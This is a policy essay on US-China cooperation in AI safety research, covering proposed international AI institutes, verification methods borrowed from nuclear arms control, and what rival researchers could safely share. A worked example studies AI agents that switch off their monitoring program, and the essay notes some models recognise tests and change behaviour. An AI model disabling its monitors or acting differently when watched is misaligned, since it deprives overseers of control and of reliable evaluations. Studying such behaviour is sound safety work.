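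People at home may also accuse individual participants of helping an adversary. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers point to earlier cooperation between rivals and invite people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a private deal between Americans and Chinese. Western scientists at Pugwash faced the same accusation. Moscow did exploit those meetings, but it also learned from them.

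The incident channel is a fairly easy way to test both governments' intentions. A government that only wants to look cooperative can announce a channel, but it has little reason to agree on who will answer it and which incidents it must report.

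## Proposals for an international AI research institute

An AI research institute would need more than the unofficial dialogues do, including some way to study models that companies own. Several people have proposed one since 2017, and their plans differ most in which countries could join. The designers borrow mainly from CERN, RAND and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. IIASA seems to have had little influence on them.

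### A neutral hub in Switzerland

The plan most like IIASA came from Fischer and Wenger (2019), writing for the Center for Security Studies in Zurich. They worried that a few large companies, mainly American and Chinese, held most of the resources for AI research, that public laboratories were falling behind, and that governments that saw AI as a strategic asset were becoming less willing to share what they knew. They also worried that companies were under pressure to release the technology quickly, while it was still immature enough to cause accidents its designers had not foreseen.

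Fischer and Wenger proposed a politically neutral hub for basic AI research, hosted by Switzerland. It would attract leading researchers from around the world, study the technical and social risks of AI, help develop norms and good practice, and train younger scientists. Researchers from different disciplines could also build applications there for particular global problems. The short version that Diplomatic Courier published in June 2019 does not include a budget, rules on membership or voting, or an arrangement for access to companies' models.

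Switzerland would avoid one objection that counted against Vienna in the 1960s, a supposed shortage of good researchers nearby. Fischer and Wenger point out that it has excellent technical universities, start-ups and offices of global technology companies. Their argument also relies heavily on its political neutrality. But neutrality mattered less than money and tax in the negotiations over IIASA, so a Swiss government that wanted the hub would probably have to pay for a good part of it.

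The plan gives the United States and China less reason to take part than it gives other countries. Fischer and Wenger wanted to spread influence over AI more widely and make other regions less dependent on a few powerful companies and governments. This would appeal to a country without a frontier developer, but the American and Chinese governments might see it as an attempt to reduce their lead. By contrast, the American and Soviet governments paid for IIASA because each expected to gain something from the other.

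In January 2024 the Swiss foreign ministry and the federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne launched a more modest project with partners abroad, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). ICAIN helps researchers who lack powerful computers, particularly in Africa, get time on European supercomputers for projects with a public benefit. This addresses Fischer and Wenger's complaint about concentrated resources. But ICAIN is a network, so it does not bring rival scientists together in one building for a year or two, and it shares computing power rather than access to companies' models.

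### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four bodies that governments, companies and others might set up. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on advanced AI, much as the IPCC does for climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and might check whether countries complied. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lacked it. An AI Safety Project would do technical research.

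The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers ample computing power, engineering staff and access to advanced models. They would study how reliably models do what their developers intend and what dangerous abilities they have, and look for better ways to train, secure and monitor them. Ho and colleagues argue that the world probably spends too little on this work because safety is a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. They do not name a host or estimate the cost, but CERN, one of the two institutions they use as a model for the project, spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

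They expect the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start the project because these groups take the risk more seriously than most. Membership would broaden later so that developers everywhere would recognise the results. IIASA's organisers, by contrast, decided not to start without the Soviets. If an AI project invited China after a few years, China would be asked to accept rules that others had written. A similar objection helped keep China away from Pugwash.

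ITER, their other model, is more encouraging on this point. Its members, which include the United States, Russia and China, supply most of the reactor as parts built in their own countries. But commercial fusion is decades away, so they have few trade secrets to protect from one another.

Ho and colleagues worry most about access to models. A researcher with enough access to a model could copy its weights, the numbers that define it. Someone who could only use the model might still collect its answers and train an imitation on them, or work out enough about its design to build a similar one. Companies would therefore hesitate to agree to give the project the access it needed. A leak could cost them money and also spread dangerous technology.

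Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up information so that few people see all of it, controlling researchers' access to the models, and reviewing work internally. They also point out that some research needs less access. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions through an interface, while the model stays on the company's computers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires the weights, but may not require those of the newest model.

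Each of these remedies has a drawback. Someone could use distillation to copy a model through this kind of interface. Older models are easier to obtain, and Ho and colleagues note that last year's frontier models are often widely available, but what researchers learn from them may not hold for newer ones. Restricting membership has the most serious drawback. If the project admitted only countries that American companies and officials trusted, it would almost certainly exclude China and so lack the broad membership that was supposed to get its findings accepted everywhere. IIASA could admit both blocs because it had no secrets to protect.

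Ho and colleagues also fear that the project would take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. These researchers may do better work close to the development teams, whose methods they need to understand, and a company that lost them might release less safe products. Ho and colleagues propose dual appointments or advisory roles for company staff, and suggest that the concern may also fade if safety work becomes a separate profession. Staff with dual appointments could not share much of what they learned at one employer with the other, so these appointments would ease the shortage of people more than the shortage of information.

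They end undecided about whether the project would be the best way to make AI safer. They are more confident about the commission's aim, although it would have little research to assess. The IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was no comparable literature on the risks of advanced AI. They therefore consider combining the project and the commission, so that the commission could do research where evidence was missing.

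Governments have since made more progress with assessment than with joint research. More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with backing from over 30 countries. In 2023, Ho and colleagues hoped a planned British taskforce might grow into a multilateral research effort, but it became Britain's national AI safety institute. The US government dismantled and repurposed its equivalent after less than two years, according to Wallsten (2026) in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*.

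### How "CERN for AI" became a European project

The comparison with CERN predates the AI Safety Project and originally had little to do with safety. In 2017 Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and AI entrepreneur, suggested in the *New York Times* that AI needed an international effort like CERN. He thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and companies had little incentive to share their results. He wanted scientists from many countries to pursue a common goal, such as teaching machines to read, and to make their work a public good.

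European researchers soon began using the phrase for a European project. The founders of CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, took up the comparison with CERN in 2018. Their vision paper, by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, begins with the need for a European strategy and presents AI as a driver of growth and competitiveness. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does.

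The most ambitious proposal is *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It proposes an institution that would build its own frontier models, with trustworthy AI as its core mission. The institution would have a single research centre and between one and five computing centres elsewhere. It would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over three years (€35 billion in the web version of the plan), mostly for computing power. Private companies could contribute after rigorous screening and build on the institution's public research.

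Juijn and colleagues justify the sum by pointing to how far Europe had fallen behind in computing power. Its shared public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, many of them older, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. No single European government or company could close this gap. If the institution trained its own models, it would not need American companies to give it access to theirs, a problem that Ho and colleagues could not solve.

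But the institution would not be neutral. The European Union would host it and admit "like-minded" countries from outside the EU as partners, which is very unlikely to include China. Juijn and colleagues want it to strengthen Europe's economy and strategic autonomy, and to help Europe respond to threats such as cyberwarfare. If it succeeded, it would become a third competitor to China and the United States, though perhaps a more careful one.

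Marcus's proposal and the Brussels plan can both reasonably be named after CERN. European states founded CERN in 1954 partly so that their physicists could keep up with the Americans. It published its results and welcomed visitors from both blocs. Marcus adopted CERN's openness, while Juijn and colleagues mainly adopted its pooling of European money. Particle physicists could have both openness and pooled funding because their discoveries had no obvious military or commercial use.

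The plan has had some influence in Brussels. The European Commission has announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a scheme that would create von der Leyen's research council. In a submission to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations argued that a well-designed RAISE could provide the research centre it had proposed. The frontier models and most of the money are in the other part of the plan, the computing centres.

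### Fourteen scholars

Scott Wallsten, the president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, thinks an institute should start by working out the concepts that AI governance needs, which would cost much less. He attributes the lack of progress in AI governance to the fact that nobody has done this. People use "AI safety" for at least four different things: making systems pursue the intended goals, testing them for dangerous abilities, making them reliable in use, and designing institutions to govern them. A researcher, a Pentagon strategist and a regulator can therefore agree that AI safety is important while meaning different things by it.

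Wallsten proposes an independent institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of around $12 million a year. The European plan would cost roughly a thousand times as much each year. The scholars would choose their own subjects, as they do at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They would examine whether companies' safety rules change what the companies do, build mathematical models of competition in AI, work through scenarios for regulators, and establish the facts after an incident. He says they would study companies and governments rather than particular models, so they would not need access to proprietary models or training data.

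Much of his design is meant to protect the institute from the people who pay for it. He cites the fate of the American safety institute as a warning about government bodies, and Oxford's closure of its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 as a warning about universities. He thinks institutes that depend on industry drift towards whatever everyone can agree on. His institute would be independent of government, universities and industry, far from any political capital, and funded by an endowment that the donors could not take back. If it spent 4 per cent of the endowment a year, it would need about $300 million at the start.

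An endowment would have helped IIASA when its American funding stopped in 1982, although the institute's yearly dues gave each member a regular reason to check whether the research was still worth paying for.

Wallsten's main example is RAND. Over about fifteen years, RAND and researchers connected with it developed ideas such as second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. He argues that these ideas made it possible to govern nuclear weapons. But RAND advised only one side, and ideas developed on one side can take years to explain to the other, as the argument against missile defences did. An institute that wanted its ideas accepted in Beijing would benefit from including Chinese scholars among the fourteen from the start, which would be relatively easy because they would handle no secret technology.

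Wallsten takes several objections seriously. Governance might entrench the largest companies, existing bodies might do the job if they had more money, and AI might be a problem that no institution can solve. He answers that waiting also has a downside, because governments are already basing rules on untested assumptions. This is a good case for spending $12 million a year, but the institute would not replace experiments on AI systems and could not tell a regulator whether a particular safeguard works.

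### OpenAI's proposals for an international body

On 13 May 2026, as President Trump prepared to meet President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects civilian nuclear plants. One way to build it would be to link the US Commerce Department's AI centre with other countries' safety institutes. Claims Journal's fuller version of the story, published under the same title (2026), adds that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

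In OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. It should enable the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can catch up. The proposal is notable because Sam Altman is the company's chief executive and Jakub Pachocki its chief scientist. However, they give it only one paragraph and do not say where the organisation would be, who would belong, what it would cost or who could order a slowdown.

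On 1 July, Altman added some of the missing details in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he proposed a forum of government representatives, independent experts and others. It would set standards, impartially analyze what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and act as a check on the companies. Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology.

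Offering access is a sensible way to attract members, and Ho and colleagues had suggested something similar for their Frontier AI Collaborative. But OpenAI may not be free to make the offer. SiliconANGLE notes that the company had agreed to release its next models first to partners that the American government approved, soon after the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Any promise of access would depend on Washington, so a country that counted on that promise would be relying on the United States rather than on a neutral institution.

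The comparison with the IAEA is also weaker for the countries that matter most. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the agency from 1957, but its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them, and have never had the power to stop either superpower from making more weapons. SiliconANGLE adds that inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, while companies train their models inside data centres that outsiders can barely observe.

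By the autumn the company was concentrating on standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for national and international standards that complement each other, common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, and insists that the United States should lead. The company released it after talks between American and Chinese officials and shortly before Altman was due to address the United Nations (Curi 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). Incident reporting was the part most likely to interest both governments, which agreed on their own incident channel later that week. None of these texts proposes a laboratory where American and Chinese researchers would work together.

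### The organisation in Shanghai

China's government proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026).

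The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. No major Western democracy signed. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined two weeks later. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026), and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to ratify it. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

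WAICO's stated aims include safe AI, but its planned work is mostly about access and trade. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Chinese foreign ministry emphasises practical cooperation with developing countries and training for them. These are reasonable goals for the members, few of which have a frontier developer, but they do not require anyone to open a frontier model to foreign researchers.

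China says more countries are welcome to join WAICO, so the United States could presumably apply. But it would have to join Iran, Cuba and Russia in a treaty organisation that its main rival founded and hosts. IIASA avoided a similar difficulty over East Germany by being nongovernmental, which WAICO, as a treaty organisation, is not. China would have a similar objection to a US-led forum, even if OpenAI wanted China to take part.

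The plans and existing bodies sort as follows. The last column is a judgement about politics as well as formal rules.

| Main function | Plan or body | Could both the United States and China join? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AI research and training | Swiss research hub | Yes in principle, but neither has a strong reason to |
| Joint research on AI safety | AI Safety Project | Perhaps later, if security rules did not exclude China |
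| Building frontier models | European "CERN for AI" | No; the United States might be a partner, but China almost certainly could not |
| Research on how to govern AI | Institute of fourteen scholars | Scholars from both could; governments would not be members |
| Sharing computing power | ICAIN | Perhaps, through universities and computing centres |
| Setting standards and assessing risk | US-led forum | OpenAI has suggested it, but neither government has agreed |
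| Setting standards and helping developing countries | WAICO | Formally yes, but the United States is very unlikely to |

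## What AI research rivals could safely share

IIASA could leave its offices unlocked because it did no secret work. An AI safety institute that did no secret work would have to give up much of its subject, because its researchers would often need close access to models that companies guard. Their findings could also make models more capable. For example, a method that makes an AI agent reliably follow instructions makes it safer, but also more useful to an army.

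How serious this problem is depends on the topic, and several groups of researchers have tried to sort topics by risk.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of rival countries doing technical safety research together. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might help a country that is behind catch up with the leader. It might expose secrets from other fields, such as the weak points of a power grid if the researchers were studying how AI could attack one. And it might let someone do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

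American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues find that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country for American researchers' foreign co-authors, and stayed ahead. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cover little of the period since governments began to treat AI as a strategic technology. They show that scientists were willing to work together, but not whether anything sensitive leaked.

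Bucknall and colleagues then compare four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main risk between rivals | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Check only agreed claims; publish the design and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | A country bends the standard to suit its own companies | Keep to knowledge that everyone already has |
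| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build more capable or harmful systems | Share testing software rather than general computing power |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Testing methods reveal how to get more out of a model | Test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation than the other two, though they do not advise against those. Verification is easier because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made. For example, checking that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset that both sides already have would uncover nothing new, whereas working out what data the developer used would. They compare such verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft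 photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

Protocols are low-risk because they consist mostly of what experts already know. Evaluations are harder to share safely because testers try to get the best performance a model is capable of, and the techniques they use can be useful outside testing. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.

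These are expert judgements rather than measurements. The analysis by Bucknall and colleagues suggests that a joint project is fairly safe if both sides already know most of what they would have to share, if the result is used to check a model or machine rather than improve it, and if each side can inspect whatever the other contributes. It does not cover how much good cooperation in each area would do, but an institute should also choose work that is worth more when rivals do it together, since each side could do other work at home without any risk. Protocols and verification both meet this condition. Protocols mainly require meetings, while verification also requires engineers to build and attack devices together, so it makes the best case for a shared laboratory.

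### What other experts would put on the agenda

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) list topics for unofficial dialogues. They wanted to avoid spreading knowledge of how to build more powerful systems or revealing how capable a country's systems already are. Participants can reveal capabilities by accident, for example by mentioning which research their company is funding.

Most of their topics concern governance, such as what developers have learned from outside audits, how each country regulates AI, which "red lines" nobody should cross and how an accident might become a catastrophe. Scholars have begun to work on some of these. In March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Fudan University compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

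Guest and Williams also list technical work that they think would do little to make AI more powerful, including keeping AI systems safe when they interact, stopping them from seeking too much influence, and detecting unusual and possibly dangerous behavior. They would even let rivals exchange technical details of tests for one kind of dangerous ability, the kind that could help a misaligned system escape oversight. This is sensible, since no government wants its own AI to escape oversight. However, they considered only leaks from discussing the topics on the agenda, not the possibility that a participant is a spy.

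A much larger group, of more than 100 people from 11 countries, met in Singapore in April 2025. It included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and all participants contributed in a personal capacity. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. In all three it identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would gain by sharing what they know. It compares these to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate although they are competitors. The idea comes partly from Bucknall and colleagues, so the two documents do not independently support each other.

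The Singapore participants suggested that if a developer discovers a new model could help criminals, warning others may be in everyone's interest, but the methods that brought out the dangerous ability may be too sensitive to share. Some experts would go further. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy argues that the two countries should be able to exchange the best ways of probing models for help with biological and chemical weapons. Sharing only warnings seems safer, because the other side can then look for the problem without learning how to bring out the dangerous ability.

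Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. Its contributors included employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and many more companies took part than in most unofficial dialogues. It also qualified the claim that managing AI's risks is often a mutual interest with the phrase "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". Frontier models are among the most sensitive intellectual property, so companies can agree that a problem deserves research without agreeing to open their models to the researchers.

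### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

American and Soviet scientists eventually did joint technical work related to nuclear weapons, but outside Pugwash and IIASA. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the two countries' nuclear test sites. Within weeks, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. These instruments formed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

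The Soviets then built three permanent stations, and the Americans supplied seismometers to go about 90 metres underground. The two sides expected these instruments to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons, thousands of times weaker than the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests when the project began, and when it resumed them in 1987, it had the American instruments switched off during each explosion. The Soviets could therefore share how their rock carried seismic waves without revealing how their weapons performed.

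The rock turned out to matter a great deal. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the American government had accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, *Y*, from its seismic magnitude, *m*, with a formula of the form

*m = a + b log₁₀ Y*

where *a* depends on the local geology. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under Kazakhstan, so the same explosion registers as larger in Kazakhstan. Suppose the difference is 0.4 units of magnitude and *b* is 0.8. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of more than 470.

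In their Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with showing that mutual monitoring worked and that the alleged Soviet violations were a mistake, and with getting stalled negotiations moving. A Russian account might be expected to reject the allegations, but the difference in geology is real. The project also did what the sealed stations proposed in 1962 were meant to do, and it began without the two governments first agreeing on the number of stations.

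The governments went further in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions on site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans favoured a method that uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Soviets trusted seismometers more, which can work from much farther away. The two sides used both methods on the same explosions so that they could compare the results. They also exchanged the yields of several past tests, which helped seismologists correct their formulas.

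Each side had to let foreigners work close to a live nuclear device, and each learned the size of the explosion without learning how the device worked. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which then came into force. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of rivals cooperating on verification. It is a good example, but AI researchers have no equivalent of a bomb's yield, a single number whose meaning and limit both sides had already agreed on.

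### Turning AI promises into something to measure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western authors, tries to make AI commitments similarly checkable. It argues that governments first need to turn their goals into concrete claims. Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives an example of such a claim in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*: the model running on certain computers is the same one that passed certain tests. A broad claim such as "our AI is safe" could not be checked in this way.

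Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These correspond roughly to methods that others are already developing.

Oversight depends on people and institutions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) discusses audits by official bodies and protection for employees who report that their company's claims are false. It also warns that developers' reports about themselves cannot replace outside checks. Oversight needs the least new technology, but an auditor with enough access to be useful could also learn a company's secrets.

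A developer can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. One method is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted while working on it and issues a signed statement identifying the program it ran. OpenMined, a software organisation, has tried this with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and an article in Lawfare argues that companies could use the approach widely today. Between rivals, though, the proof depends on trust in the processor, so a Chinese inspector, for example, would have to trust that an American chip's signed statement was true.

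Infrastructure-based checks might avoid that problem by monitoring the computers from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps an AI computing cluster's network connections and records the traffic for later checking. It relies on digital fingerprints, which are short numbers calculated from much longer data. Changing the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint, but the fingerprint does not reveal the data. A company could therefore keep its traffic private and still be caught if it later gave inspectors a false version. The device is so far only a schematic design.

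No single verification method is likely to be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that draw on AI chips, monitors attached to them and people. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) adds that negative claims are especially hard to verify. A monitor can show what happened in the data centre where it is installed, but not that no secret data centre exists elsewhere.

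Shih and colleagues also discuss how to make research on these methods trustworthy to both countries. They say that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and people who work in the industry. This advice is cautious, but it fits the seismic experiments, in which each side learned things about the other's test site that it could not have learned from published papers. Bucknall and colleagues make a practical suggestion, which is to develop the tools in the open and reward anyone who finds a flaw. The two papers share at least two authors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

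People mainly worried about competition also see a use for verification. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines the American government taking over development of AI that matches or exceeds humans at every mental task, probably to get there before its adversaries. She still recommends that the project develop verification technology and work with other countries on standards. An early start would help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, but only after substantial preparation, including developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing private information.

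### A worked example: testing an open-weight model

Evaluations are riskier to share than verification methods, but laboratories can remove much of the risk by choosing a suitable model and question. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory want to know how often an AI agent switches off its monitoring program when the program interferes with its task. They use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and pick one from each country so that neither side feels accused.

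The teams first agree on what counts as switching off the monitor. Each then writes half of the test scenarios. Both download the same files, compare digital fingerprints to make sure the models are identical, and run all the scenarios on their own computers. Finally, they compare results.

| | Who supplies it | What the other side sees | Possible misuse | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Their developers, who have already published them | Nothing new | Removing the safeguards, which anyone can already try | None needed beyond normal care |
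| Scenarios | Each team writes half | What the other team worries about | Training a model to pass the test, or to evade monitors better | Keep some scenarios back; avoid details of real monitoring systems |
| Testing software | Both teams | All of the code | Hiding a backdoor in it | Publish the code; run it on isolated machines |
| Methods for getting the most out of a model | Each team keeps its own | Only the scores | Improving one's own models, if the methods leak | Use only published methods in the joint test |
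| Results | Both teams | How often each model fails | Publicity against the other country's developers | Agree in advance to publish everything |

Even this modest project would let the teams check whether they measure the same thing, which neither could easily do alone. Suppose the Chinese team finds that a model switches off the monitor in 6 per cent of 400 runs, and the American team finds 9 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 400), or 1.9 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. With 1,600 runs each, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. A 3-point gap would then almost certainly mean that the laboratories were doing something differently, and they could look for the cause. If both instead saw no failures in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a model that fails that often has a 5 per cent chance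 of getting through 300 runs without failing.

A good score could also be misleading. Casper and colleagues report that some frontier models can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A joint team would have the same problem as any other tester.

Both countries have a practical interest in such tests. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use Chinese models too. The safeguards on open-weight models are also relatively easy to remove, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

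As with tests of any older model, the findings may not hold for the newest ones. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. To test closed models, the teams would need what the Singapore participants call double-blindness, where the testers cannot access the weights and the developer cannot see the exact tests. That would require secure hardware that both countries trust, so progress on evaluations depends partly on progress on verification.

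Politics and commerce could hinder sharing even when no secrets are involved. Singapore and South Korea, which are not rivals, have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*. The rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (2026). It may also be unclear who should represent China. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that responsibility for AI is spread across many Chinese agencies, and that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

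### Can safety be separated from capability?

Sceptics doubt that anyone can draw these lines, and some research meant to make AI safer has also made it more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer, partly for safety, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Guest and Williams add a less obvious case. Interpretability research done for safety, which nobody would have listed as a dangerous topic beforehand, seems to have helped others build models that can handle longer texts.

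The Singapore reports also unintentionally support the sceptics. Casper and colleagues recommend research on the safety of AI agents partly because unreliable agents are holding back adoption. They mean this to encourage companies and governments, but if safety research removes an obstacle to using AI agents, it does so for a rival's companies and armed forces too.

Some critics also doubt Beijing's good faith, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. This objection applies least to verification research, because verification is meant to make good faith unnecessary.

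Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, replies in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that safeguards need not make AI weaker, and that developers could prove facts about their models without revealing the weights. The point about proof is more useful here, because a sceptic who fears helping a rival will not be reassured to hear that safe AI can also be powerful.

The overlap between safety and capability research varies by topic. Feedback training changes how a model behaves, so it can easily make the model more useful. A device that records a data centre's traffic, or a form for reporting incidents, does not change the model. Interpretability falls in between, and an institute would have to judge interpretability projects one by one and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

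Sharing research is also less risky if the rival would have learned the same thing anyway. Researchers published the method of training AI from human feedback in 2017, so a ban on joint work would not have kept it from China. This argument is weaker for methods that companies now keep secret, which are often the ones safety researchers would most like to study because they shape how the newest models behave.

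## What a host country would have to provide

Austria gave IIASA a restored palace, exempted it from taxes and customs duties, and admitted researchers from both blocs. McDonald also credits Austrian officials with helping Howard Raiffa deal with the local bureaucracy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which was already in Vienna, lent him offices and staff.

Many rich countries could do as much for an AI institute. Researchers and chips would be harder to provide, because the Chinese government decides which Chinese researchers may leave the country and the US government controls where the best chips may go.

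### Permission to leave

China's State Council published new travel regulations in July 2026, effective 15 September. Under the text Xinhua published, central government departments may stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken rules on exporting goods or technology and might endanger industrial or technological security. The text states no maximum length for the ban. Officials must normally give written reasons, but they can withhold them if giving them might harm national security. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, thinks outsiders will learn how broadly Beijing interprets the rules only when it applies them, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

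Less formal controls would probably affect an institute more. According to the Taiwanese site Newtalk, which summarises a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to go abroad since earlier this year. More recently, officials have told some executives that their spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips. These controls are not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover. InternetUA, summarising the same report, says officials became more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing later made Meta undo the purchase.

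The family rule would hamper an institute like IIASA much more than a dialogue like Pugwash, because a scientist can attend a three-day conference alone but few people would take a two-year post abroad without their family.

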